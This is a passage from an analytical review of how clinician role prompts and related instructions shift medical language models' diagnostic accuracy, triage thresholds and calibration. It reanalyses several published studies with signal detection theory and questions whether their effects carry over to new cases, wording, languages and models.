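The department can add information, because heart disease is more common in a cardiology clinic than elsewhere. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* uses this argument to justify another test, which strengthened the direction of the relevant chapter while a model wrote its own diagnosis. Three models named the correct chapter in 1.1 to 2.3 more notes per hundred, while strengthening the wrong direction made them worse. But the test took the direction from each note's true chapter, as if every patient's department matched their diagnosis. Cardiologists also see patients whose chest pain comes from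 acid reflux. Heart disease is often the most plausible wrong diagnosis for these patients, so a misleading role should do the most harm in such cases.

A role inferred from the case adds no information the model didn't already have. If the model mistakes heart failure for pneumonia, it will assign itself a lung specialist's role and may become more committed to the mistake. *MeDxAgent* (2026), a diagnostic system made of several cooperating models, gave diagnoses in the correct specialty in 70.4% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how often an inferred specialty would fit. Most of the rest fell in clinically neighbouring specialties.

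If the role fitted the case 70.4% of the time and did no harm when it didn't fit, Qwen3-8B-Base's gain of 5.9 points would shrink to about 4.1. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the wrong roles would be concentrated in the cases where the model most needed help, and a neighbouring specialty is more likely to mislead it than a random one.

A fair test would run the same notes with no role, a role based on the admitting department, a role inferred by the model, and a role based on the final diagnosis code. The department would have to be the one recorded on arrival, before anyone settled on a diagnosis. The difference in accuracy between the code-based and department-based roles would show how much of the 2.9-to-11.2-point gain depends on knowing the answer in advance.

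## Roles that change how readily a model calls a case urgent

The role "You are an emergency physician" gives few clues about which organ is diseased, but it may change how urgent a model rates the case. Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is, such as sending someone with indigestion to hospital by ambulance. Under-triage means treating it as less urgent than it is, such as telling the man with the torn aorta to see his doctor next week. A role that makes a model call more cases urgent will usually reduce under-triage and increase over-triage, so its effect on accuracy depends on which patients are in the test.

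### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

*Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making* (Mohan, Switzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of trauma care in which 45 emergency physicians transferred 84% of severely injured patients to a specialist hospital, but also 37% of those with minor injuries. Training could raise the 84% by teaching the physicians to recognise severe injuries, which would improve their discrimination. It could also persuade them to transfer patients whenever they are in doubt, which would lower their threshold and raise the 37% too.

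Signal detection theory, which Mohan and colleagues used, measures discrimination and threshold separately. If H is the share of emergencies that a model calls emergencies and F is the share of other cases that it calls emergencies, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model is better at telling urgent cases from non-urgent ones, and a lower c means it has a lower threshold for calling a case urgent.

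Here is an invented example. A role raises a model's detection of emergencies from 70% to 90% and lowers its correct reassurance of other patients from 80% to 60%. If a share p of the patients are emergencies, accuracy is

accuracy = p · H + (1 − p) · (1 − F)

| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | 70% | 90% |
| Other patients correctly reassured | 80% | 60% |
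| Accuracy if 90% are emergencies | 71% | 87% |
| Accuracy if 10% are emergencies | 79% | 63% |

The role raises accuracy by 16 points in one setting and lowers it by 16 in the other, although its effect on each type of patient is the same in both. If half the cases were emergencies, accuracy would not change. The role mainly lowers the model's threshold for calling a case urgent (c), from 0.16 to −0.51, while the model's ability to tell emergencies from other cases (d′) rises only from 1.37 to 1.53. If d′ had not changed, detecting 90% of emergencies would have lowered correct reassurance to about 53%.

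The same problem arises outside medicine. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of damaged buildings, notes that a lower threshold can raise accuracy when many buildings are unsafe, even if discrimination gets worse. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two small models that scored almost the same on a test of when to use a software tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples. The researchers also made models readier to act by training each one to imitate a copy of itself with altered internal activity. Accuracy rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready.

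### Emergency roles on stroke patients and routine cases

*The Persona Paradox* (January 2026) tested roles on the cases of 1,466 patients seen in an emergency department for a suspected stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke), and on 201 routine cases described by their symptoms. For each case, the model had to choose between staying at home, routine medical care and emergency care.

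The role prompts were "You are a" followed by the role, either emergency physician or emergency nurse. The two non-medical controls were a "helpful assistant" role and an unchanged system prompt. Everything else stayed the same, and the models ran at temperature 0. Four of the five models were versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters. The fifth was MedGemma, with 27 billion.

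The paper measured three outcomes for each group, including calibration error and consistency. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the three letters. Consistency is how often the model wrote the letter with the highest probability.

| Outcome | Emergency cases | Primary-care cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Up to about 20 points higher | About 10 points lower |
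| Calibration error | Up to about 20 points lower | Higher |
| Consistency | About 4 points higher in the 72B model, mixed in others | About 20 points lower in some smaller models |

The abstract describes the losses in primary care as comparable to the gains in emergency care, but the loss in accuracy was only about half the largest gain. The 20-point loss in primary care was in consistency.

The improvement in calibration may simply reflect the improvement in accuracy. If a model stays 95% confident in every answer while its accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, its calibration error falls from 25 points to 5. The reverse would happen in primary care, where lower accuracy would raise the calibration error.

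*The Persona Paradox* also reports that the opposing effects cancel out across all cases, leaving a modest net improvement. The largest effects it reports can't cancel out this way if every patient counts equally. A 20-point gain on 1,466 patients is about 293 more correct answers, and a 10-point loss on 201 patients is about 20 fewer, so overall accuracy would rise by about 16 points. Either the typical gain was much smaller than 20 points or the paper gave the two groups equal weight.

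### Evidence for a lower threshold

We would expect these opposite effects in the two groups if emergency roles lowered the threshold for calling a case an emergency. Changes in risk propensity, the share of all cases that a model labels an emergency, also suggest a lower threshold. Medical roles raised this share by as much as 0.21, in the 7B model, which is about 350 more emergency labels over 1,667 cases. At most 201 of these could have gone to routine cases, so at least 149 must have gone to the stroke patients.

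The extra emergency labels could still reflect better discrimination, because the 149 stroke patients may have been emergencies that the model had missed. To separate the explanations, we need H and F for each role, and the paper reports neither. If every patient in the emergency group had an emergency label, accuracy in that group is H. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) makes this point about its own emergency cases, which no chatbot could over-triage. If the stroke patients were all labeled as emergencies, a program that always answered C would get every one of them right.

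The routine group's accuracy doesn't give F, because it also depends on choosing correctly between A and B. A role that shifted answers from "stay home" to "routine care" could lower accuracy without adding any emergency labels.

Even if accuracy in the routine group were a clean measure of correct reassurance, a 20-point gain and a 10-point loss could mean different things depending on where the model started:

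| Emergencies detected | Others correctly reassured | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% → 90% | 80% → 70% | 1.37 → 1.81 |
| 50% → 70% | 95% → 85% | 1.64 → 1.56 |

In both rows, the role lowers the threshold. It also clearly improves discrimination in the first row, but makes it slightly worse in the second.

The two groups also differ in more than urgency. The stroke records had structured fields for symptoms, vital signs and medical history, and nearly all concerned one kind of illness. For the routine cases, the paper cites a study of emergency-department patients, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023). If the routine cases came from those patients, the group's name describes the care the patients needed rather than where they sought it.

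The word "emergency" may itself affect the model's answers, because it appears in both the role and option C. The cardiologist role had a similar problem, since it pointed to the circulatory chapter. Testing "You are an emergency department receptionist" would show whether the word alone is enough to produce the effect. The paper didn't test a primary-care role either. If "You are a family doctor" raised accuracy on routine cases and lowered it on stroke cases, the effect would depend on the kind of doctor rather than on medical roles in general.

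A lower threshold is therefore a plausible explanation of the results, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it. A table of the labels each model gave under each role, beside the correct labels, would let readers calculate H and F.

A role could raise both H and F by making the model rate every patient as being at higher risk, or by making it call a case urgent at a lower level of risk. Those rates alone would not show which had happened. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people rate a patient's risk before choosing a triage level. They did not vary the role, but asking the same two questions under each role would show whether it changes the risk ratings or the triage level chosen at a given rating.

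### Bold doctors and cautious doctors

The study also tested "bold" and "cautious" versions of the emergency physician. Which version sent more patients to hospital depended on the model. In the 72B model it was the cautious doctor, with a risk propensity of 0.72 against 0.69 for the bold one. In MedGemma it was the bold doctor, at 0.87 against 0.85. In three of the five models, both versions called slightly more cases urgent than the plain emergency physician did.

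These differences are small. A gap of 0.03 is about 50 of the 1,667 cases, and the study did not test whether rewording the prompt without changing its meaning would change as many. The evidence is enough to show that the two words are unreliable controls, but too weak to show that they push different models in opposite directions.

The paper's other measure, risk sensitivity, is unrelated to d′ and is the number of over-triage errors divided by the number of under-triage errors. The cautious doctor role raised the 72B model's ratio from 0.01 to 0.14, while in MedGemma the bold doctor role had the higher ratio. The ratio depends heavily on the mix of patients. In the invented example, the same role has a ratio of 0.44 when 90% of patients are emergencies and 36 when 10% are. In a test with seven times as many stroke patients as routine cases, a low ratio is therefore weak evidence that a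 model is reluctant to call cases urgent.

"Cautious" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether too little care or too much is the worse mistake. A cautious doctor may hesitate to send a patient home, but may also hesitate to order a scan or an admission that the patient doesn't need.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave models that information directly. Their prompts said, for example, that missing an emergency was ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral. If a missed emergency costs C_miss and an unnecessary referral costs C_extra, the best policy is to refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

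threshold = C_extra / (C_extra + C_miss)

With a ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a triage decision. They then compared the two to find which ratio best fitted the model's behaviour.

Most models changed their decisions in the intended direction. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed their decisions less than the ratios required, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed theirs with little or no reasoning. The study did not compare cost ratios with role prompts on the same model, so part of the contrast with the "bold" and "cautious" prompts may be due to the study's models being newer and stronger.

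The cases came from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In that test, the service caught about 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. Only 64 of the 576 cases in the main analysis were emergencies. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 85%, which is lower than the 89% a program would have scored by never referring anyone.

Models' probability estimates in this study separated emergencies from other cases very well. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen other case, was between 0.95 and 0.99. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the service's under-triage came from its threshold. They also found that it caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms, so the threshold does not explain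 everything. (OpenAI's documentation listed GPT-5-mini as the model behind the service.)

### What clinicians and models preferred

*The Persona Paradox* also tested whether medical roles make replies seem safer. The models answered 466 questions designed to invite unsafe advice, in which the user said that they had no access to proper medical care and that a friend had recommended something. Three models, GPT-5 and the 70B and 72B versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, then ranked the replies for safety, helpfulness and factual accuracy without seeing the roles. Two of these judges were ranking replies they had written themselves.

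The judges often disagreed on individual cases. Across the tests, a majority chose the same top role only 43% to 53% of the time, and agreement beyond chance was close to zero. On average, they ranked replies with medical roles higher on all three qualities, but there were exceptions within categories. For example, on questions that invited unlicensed medical practice, they ranked the 72B model's replies as more helpful with no role than with the emergency physician role.

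Three clinicians then compared pairs of replies, one written with a medical role and one without, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They judged 50 pairs for safety and 50 pairs of triage explanations for quality of reasoning. The table shows how often they preferred the reply written with the medical role.

| Judgments included | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 50% | 77.5% | 59.2% |
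| Confidence of at least 70% | 83.0% | 65.5% |

The paper reports low confidence in 95.9% of the 149 reasoning judgments, which would leave only about six with higher confidence. The 59.2% preference rate can't come from six judgments, because it requires at least 49. The 95.9% must therefore use a different cut-off or count something else, such as cases where at least one of the three clinicians was unsure.

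The researchers used only pairs of replies on which all three model judges had agreed. In each task, the judges preferred the medical role in 25 pairs and the non-medical role in the other 25. The contrast between these replies is unusually clear, so 77.5% is not an estimate of how often clinicians would prefer a medical role on ordinary questions.

The even split also weakens the paper's claim that the clinicians validated the model judges on safety. If the clinicians had always agreed with the judges, they would have preferred the medical role in about half of the pairs. They preferred it in 77.5% of their confident judgments, so they must have disagreed with the judges in at least 27.5% of them, unless they were confident mostly about pairs where the judges had favoured the medical role.

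Agreement among the three clinicians was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure comes from only 16 safety responses. The clinicians also co-wrote the paper, although they did not know which role had produced each reply. Their preferences are modest evidence that medical roles make advice look safer to a doctor, but they don't show that patients who followed the advice would come to less harm.

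### Time pressure and safety priority

An emergency physician is usually in a hurry and is trained to rule out the worst. A role that names the profession may bring in both traits, which could have opposite effects. *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning* (Harada, 2026) separated them by telling GPT-5.2 Pro that it was either busy or had plenty of time, and that it should put either safety or efficiency first. Combining these gave four prompts.

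The test used 28 invented emergency cases in Japanese, seven each for chest pain, abdominal pain, headache and breathlessness. The model answered each case twice under each prompt, for 224 runs in all. One case in each group was a trap, in which a step that seemed efficient was dangerous unless the model ruled something out first. The chest pain trap resembled the case of the man with the torn aorta, because the mistake was to give anti-clotting drugs before ruling out a tear.

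| Time pressure | Priority | Mean number of tests | Diagnostic breadth (bits) | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Dangerous errors in trap cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Safety | 3.38 | 2.00 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| High | Efficiency | 1.95 | 1.66 | 50 of 56 | 8 of 8 |
| Low | Safety | 4.32 | 2.15 | 56 of 56 | 0 of 8 |
| Low | Efficiency | 3.00 | 1.91 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 8 |

Diagnostic breadth is the entropy of the probabilities the model gave its five leading diagnoses. It is zero if one diagnosis has all the probability and 2.32 if all five are equally likely. Time pressure reduced testing and breadth, and putting safety first increased both.

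This is a factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors. It can show whether the effect of one factor depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. For the number of tests, putting safety first added 1.43 tests under high time pressure and 1.32 under low. The interaction is the difference between these:

(3.38 − 1.95) − (4.32 − 3.00) = 0.11

That is close to zero (p = 0.39), so the effects of the two instructions added up. However, Harada counted at most five tests per run, which may have hidden part of the effect of the most thorough prompt.

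Harada also reports no significant interaction for diagnostic breadth (p = 0.15), but this doesn't fit the published figures. Putting safety first added 0.34 bits under high time pressure and 0.24 under low. Given the reported confidence intervals, a difference of about 0.10 should have a p-value well below 0.01. The same calculation for the number of tests gives the reported p-value of 0.39. Time pressure therefore probably reduced diagnostic breadth more when efficiency came first.

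The interaction is clearest in the trap cases, where the model made the dangerous error every time it was both hurried and told to be efficient, and never otherwise. An experimenter who started from the unhurried, safety-first prompt and changed one instruction at a time would have seen no errors and might have judged both changes safe. Testing only a "busy, efficient doctor" would have produced all eight errors, but would not have shown that removing either instruction was enough to prevent them in this experiment.

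The eight errors come from only four cases, each run twice, so the pattern may depend on how those cases were written. Harada alone graded how serious the errors were. The prompts may also have differed in more than the two factors, because Harada's summary of the hurried, efficient prompt includes being concise and considering discharge, while the summary of the unhurried, efficient one includes neither. The experiment had no prompt without a role, so it can't show whether safety-first instructions improved on the model's usual behaviour or efficiency instructions worsened it.

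The decision closest to triage, whether to send the patient home, hardly changed. The model sent patients home in 18 of 112 runs under high time pressure and the same number under low. It did so in 16 runs when told to put safety first and 20 when told to put efficiency first. Safety-first prompts did improve the instructions for patients going home, which scored 4.5 out of 5 for specific warning signs and follow-up, compared with 2.6. Changing the time pressure and the priority therefore mainly affected how widely the model searched for a diagnosis and how it planned for mistakes, and *The Persona Paradox* measured neither of these.

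Time pressure may affect doctors and models similarly. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that, under time pressure, both concentrated on the services with the highest expected benefit but became less consistent.

### Personality traits and rules of conduct

A prompt can describe a doctor's personality or prescribe the doctor's behaviour, and experiments often mix the two. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, tested them separately in a simulated spine surgery department. Seven model agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. The researchers changed only the prompts for the head of department, who made the decision, and for the deputy. They kept the reports on each patient the same in every run.

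A model playing the department head chose to operate now in 57% of runs when the prompt gave the head no personality. Rules for an autocratic head, such as deciding quickly and rejecting objections, raised this to 93%. Rules for an avoidant head, such as dwelling on risks and seeking more evidence, lowered it to 2%. Surgery remained the eventual plan in at least 88% of decisions under every prompt, so the rules mainly changed how soon the department acted.

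In another version, the prompts described only traits and motives, with no mention of tests or treatment. The autocratic head's self-esteem depended on being right, and the avoidant head feared complaints. These descriptions kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect, which implies that the autocratic head operated immediately in about 78% of runs and the avoidant head in about 15%. Like the rules, the descriptions led to quick decisions, delays and extra tests, but they did not lead the head to ignore warning signs, drop backup plans or hand the decision to the family. Much of the change in urgency therefore did not require explicit instructions on how to act.

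The study can't show whether any of these heads made better decisions, because the published treatment was only one team's choice and there were no correct answers to compare with. Its results show that a role can make a model more consistent just by making it choose the same option more often. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases with no personality and in 85% to 90% with the autocratic or avoidant rules. With those rules, chance alone would produce full agreement in 81% to 86% of cases, because a head that chooses to operate now 93% of the time will usually do so three times in a row, whoever the patient is.

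## Whether the effects carry over to other questions, wording and models

A hospital that adopts a clinician prompt from a published experiment will use it on different cases, and probably on a newer model. Researchers call the difference between test cases and later cases a distribution shift. A shift can reverse a prompt's effect. For example, assigning models emergency roles raised accuracy on stroke patients but lowered it on routine cases. For most other shifts, researchers have measured how much models' accuracy falls, but have rarely tested whether a clinician prompt still helps.

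### The effect on new cases minus the effect on old ones

With A for accuracy, the change in a prompt's effect is

D = [A_new(clinician) − A_new(baseline)] − [A_old(clinician) − A_old(baseline)]

If D is zero, the effect has carried over. Calculating D takes four measurements, as in this invented example:

| | Exam questions | Patients' messages |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 80% | 60% |
| Clinician prompt | 84% | 64% |
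| Effect of the prompt | +4 | +4 |

The clinician prompt raises accuracy by four points on both the original cases and the messages, from 80% to 84% and from 60% to 64%. Because the messages are harder, someone who saw only the clinician prompt's scores would see accuracy fall from 84% to 64% and might wrongly conclude that the prompt had failed. Easier cases could lead to the opposite mistake. If accuracy on the new cases were 90% under the baseline and 88% under the clinician prompt, accuracy with the prompt would rise from 84% to 88% while the prompt's effect fell from +4 to −2 points.

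The same gain in points can also represent different shares of a model's wrong answers. A four-point gain removes one in five wrong answers when baseline accuracy is 80%, but one in ten when it is 60%. On easy tests, the ceiling effect described earlier shrinks any gain. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% of 793 Japanese medical exam questions correctly, which leaves only about 22 wrong answers for a prompt to correct.

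Estimating D takes more cases than estimating a single effect, because chance affects both. The earlier sample-size formula becomes

n per group ≈ 7.85 × (d_old + d_new) / δ²

where each d is a share of discordant pairs. If both are 9%, reliably detecting a four-point change in the effect takes about 880 cases in each group, against 440 for a four-point effect in one group.

### From exam options to free answers

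Only a few studies have tested the same medical prompt with different answer formats. Nachane's clinical method did slightly worse than the method it was compared with when questions included answer options, and better when they did not. Matched specialist roles helped with one-letter answers but not with open replies. In both cases the scoring changed along with the format.

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested three models on five decisions about the same 36 clinical cases, with and without two versions of MedPrompt, a method that adds worked examples and reasoning to the question. MedPrompt improved the choice of diagnostic tests, which was the hardest task at baseline, but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on the other tasks. A prompt's effect can therefore depend on which decision the model is asked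 to make about the same patients, although 36 cases are too few to measure the differences precisely.

Other experiments measure only how fragile the models are in general. Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Green Shielding*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnostic questions from MedQA and 921 from MedXpertQA. Hiding the answer options lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 59.9% on MedQA and from 23.2% to 19.3% on MedXpertQA. But *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that free answers scored more than three points above multiple choice in 7 of 15 comparisons. Some models ignored the required format, and one trained only on multiple choice did poorly in other formats. If the answer format can move the baseline score either way, a clinician prompt's score on free answers means little without a baseline score to compare it with.

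A smaller change is to replace the correct option with "none of the other answers", which tests whether a model recognises that the other options are all wrong. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this change to study whether high exam scores reflect reasoning or familiar patterns, and accuracy fell substantially. They compared original and altered questions, not different prompts, so the fall doesn't show what a clinician prompt would do.

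*CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on three medical question sets, varying the number of wrong options. It also measured how often the models chose "None of the Above" when the right answer was missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved most models' accuracy, but its effects were larger on MedQA than on the other two sets. The instruction had no clinical content, so this is only indirect evidence about procedure prompts. A role that makes a model more willing to commit to a diagnosis might do particularly badly when the right answer is missing. Testing the role on each question with and without the right answer would show whether it does.

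### From written cases to conversations and other hospitals

Real patients rarely supply a complete case. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into structured records, then had a model play a doctor who saw only a short extract and had to question a simulated patient. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in these consultations than with the full record. GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6%, which put it below HuatuoGPT, which fell from 60.6% to 35.9%. Changing the simulated patient's level of education shifted accuracy by a further 7 to 8 points, although the medical facts were the same.

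The instructions to the doctor did not vary, so these losses don't measure the effect of a clinician prompt. But if two models can swap ranks between records and conversations, two prompts could too. For example, a prompt that tells the model how to weigh findings can't help much in a conversation if the model never asks about them.

*Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?* (2026) compared four prompts that asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarise patients' measurements over time. Other programs then used the summaries to make predictions. The prompts were a plain request, step-by-step reasoning, a focus on trends and a style based on diagnosis codes. They performed similarly on 15 tasks within hospitals and on 30 tasks that moved from one hospital to another, though the diagnosis-code style did slightly better on the 30. This suggests that the choice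 of prompt mattered little in either setting, but the comparison uses the prompts' ranks, so it doesn't give the size of any change.

### Rewordings that leave the doctors' verdict unchanged

If rewording a case changes a model's advice, the model may be fragile, or the new wording may have changed what a sensible doctor would recommend. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Five models judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. The cases included Reddit posts, messages from cancer patients and exam questions. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's gender in the cases, and made the patients' own messages sound more emphatic or more hesitant.

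Ten physicians made 7,356 judgments, and none saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer for each case was the majority verdict of three physicians on the original version. On original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that verdict 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians agreed with it 90.5% of the time. Emphatic wording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

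Physicians were also less accurate on some reworded cases. Their accuracy on the decision about tests and referrals was 92.1% for the original cases and 84.5% for those with emphatic wording. Part of this gap could come from the mix of cases, because only patients' messages had emphatic versions, and part from rewordings that altered the clinical picture.

The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after rewording, and recalculated the baseline on exactly those cases. The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

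| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The physicians' stability is partly built in, because the researchers selected cases on which the majority had not changed its mind. The models' losses are not built in, and for DeepSeek and Qwen they are large. (The paper gives DeepSeek's overall loss as 14.2 points, but its three losses average 10.9.)

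Any claim about whether a clinician prompt still works when cases are reworded should also be tested only on cases where doctors' verdict stays the same. Suppose a hesitant rewording makes a patient sound less ill, so that doctors would now advise staying at home. If a clinician prompt leads the model to give that advice, it will be wrong according to the old answer key, and the prompt will seem to have stopped working. Excluding cases where the verdict changes removes most such errors. Some remain because two versions can get the same yes-or-no verdict and still differ clinically, as the researchers acknowledge.

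Every model received the same instruction, that it was a clinical decision support system, so the experiment measures fragility rather than the effect of a clinician prompt. Researchers could measure that effect by adding a role prompt to both versions of the stable cases.

### What neutral rewording gains and loses

The main experiment in *Green Shielding* started from 2,697 messages in which patients asked an online medical service for a diagnosis. A model rewrote each message as a short third-person summary without emotion, irrelevant detail or extra requests, and a second check compared the medical facts in the two versions. Five models then answered both.

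Li and colleagues scored the list of diagnoses in each reply against three reference lists, which held plausible diagnoses, the most likely ones, and dangerous ones that a doctor would want to rule out. The table shows the results for the patients' messages, then for the neutral summaries:

| | Diagnoses offered | Share that were plausible (%) | Likely diagnoses covered (%) | Dangerous diagnoses covered (%) |
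|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.5 → 3.8 | 84.4 → 86.6 | 64.0 → 51.2 | 32.6 → 26.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5 → 3.4 | 78.1 → 87.9 | 74.3 → 50.8 | 44.3 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.6 → 3.6 | 82.6 → 84.2 | 67.9 → 54.5 | 34.0 → 28.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 4.6 → 3.5 | 84.1 → 86.5 | 65.5 → 50.1 | 33.3 → 26.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7 → 3.6 | 80.9 → 82.9 | 65.2 → 47.0 | 27.4 → 24.9 |
| Doctors' original replies | 2.2 | 83.4 | 41.3 | 16.7 |

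Neutral wording made the lists shorter and slightly more plausible, and so more like the doctors' replies. But the models also left out more of the likely and dangerous diagnoses. A doctor may still want the shorter list, while a patient at home may be safer with the longer one.

Part of the difference may come from the question at the end of each summary rather than from tone. The rewriting instructions required every summary to end by asking for "the most likely diagnosis" and ruled out asking for a list of possibilities, which could lead a model to offer fewer diagnoses. When the researchers neutralised groups of features separately, removing irrelevant content had little effect, while changing the format or the tone had more. Adding the same final question to the patients' original messages would isolate its effect.

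The reference lists are also imperfect, since three language models wrote them. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 50 messages and agreed that at least one dangerous diagnosis was missing for 10 of them.

This experiment did not vary the role or procedure either, but its results suggest how a procedure prompt's effect could depend on the question's wording. The instruction "List the dangerous diagnoses first" might add a lot when the question is a neutral summary, which otherwise gets a short list, and less when it is an anxious message, which already gets a long one. Most exam questions read like the neutral summaries, so a test on exam questions could overstate the procedure's effect for patients who write in their own words.

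### Clinician roles in other languages

Several studies have used clinician roles in languages other than English, but none of those described here reports a role's effect in two languages. In *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that it was a highly experienced registered dietitian and gave it Japan's licensing exam for dietitians. Neither this role nor a version naming the subject area improved accuracy, overall or in any subject. However, the test was poor at detecting improvement, since giving the model the correct answers and brief explanations in advance raised its score only from 42.8% to 53.5%.

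*Can ChatGPT pass the polish national medical specialization examination* (Maciąg, Bujak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4 on five Polish orthopaedics exams in the roles of professor, specialist and resident. It averaged 81%. The specialist role did worst and its results differed significantly from the other two, while the resident role was the most consistent across exams. But the model answered all 120 questions of an exam in a single chat, so each role was tested in only five chats, and chat scores ranged from 82 to 103 correct answers. McNemar's test treats the 600 questions as independent, which may make the difference look more certain than it is. The study also didn't test the model without a role.

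*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test, uses prompts for open questions in English, German and Spanish that all tell the model it is an expert in medical knowledge. The effect of that statement on the answers can't be measured because there are no prompts without it for comparison.

Translating the instruction can itself affect performance. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave five models 114 Swiss exam questions in German, French and Italian. Instructions in English generally worked better than instructions in the language of the question, although the best models did about equally well with both. A translated clinician prompt therefore needs a baseline prompt in the same language. However, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference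 between two languages, or between published questions and new ones, with scores near the ceiling.

### Specialist prompts fitted to 525 cases

A prompt's effect can also fail to carry over because the prompt was written for the test. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system built from Gemini models and tested on the 525 cases of HealthBench Professional. One model gathers evidence and another assigns the case to a prompt for gastroenterology, ophthalmology, neurology or general medicine. Other models then write and check the reply. The final version scored 62.7%, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

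The authors chose the three specialties by finding where an earlier version lost the most points on the same 525 cases. They also wrote individual facts into the prompts, such as the risk of jawbone damage when a patient has dental work after chemoradiotherapy. This is also one of the facts they blame for replies scoring zero. Adding such a fact can fix one test case without improving replies about other patients. All the reported scores come from those 525 cases and none from cases the authors had kept aside, so the paper gives the "old" side of D but not the "new" side.

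The effect of the specialist prompts is unclear. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit them with 3.1 points, but the score rose by only 1.1 points, from 59.9% to 61.0%, when they were added. According to the paper, every evaluation before version 1.0.50 also ran only the first model in the chain, so the specialist prompts were not in use. When they were first run, the score rose from 67.4% to 67.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, it rose by 3.9 points, but several other instructions had changed as well.

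The failed changes, which the paper reports openly, show how easily a small test can mislead. A rule for requests with little information raised the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. It raised the score for surgery by 22.3 points and lowered it for rheumatology by 22.0, but those groups had only 17 and 8 cases. An instruction to write shorter replies raised the score under one grader and lowered it under the other.

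### From one model to another

Some effects keep their direction across models. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad reports that a physician roleplay lowered accuracy in all five small models, subject to the exception and the formatting problem described earlier. The size of an effect seems to carry over less well.

*Ranking-PE* (2026) measured this for instructions on reading chest X-rays. A program repeatedly revised the instructions to suit MedGemma-4B, and the researchers then gave the result to a Qwen model. The score was the area under the ROC curve, in percent:

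| Finding | Qwen before | With MedGemma's prompt | With a prompt revised for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 63.3 | 64.4 | 70.7 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.3 |
| Consolidation (fluid-filled lung) | 72.6 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| Average | 68.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |

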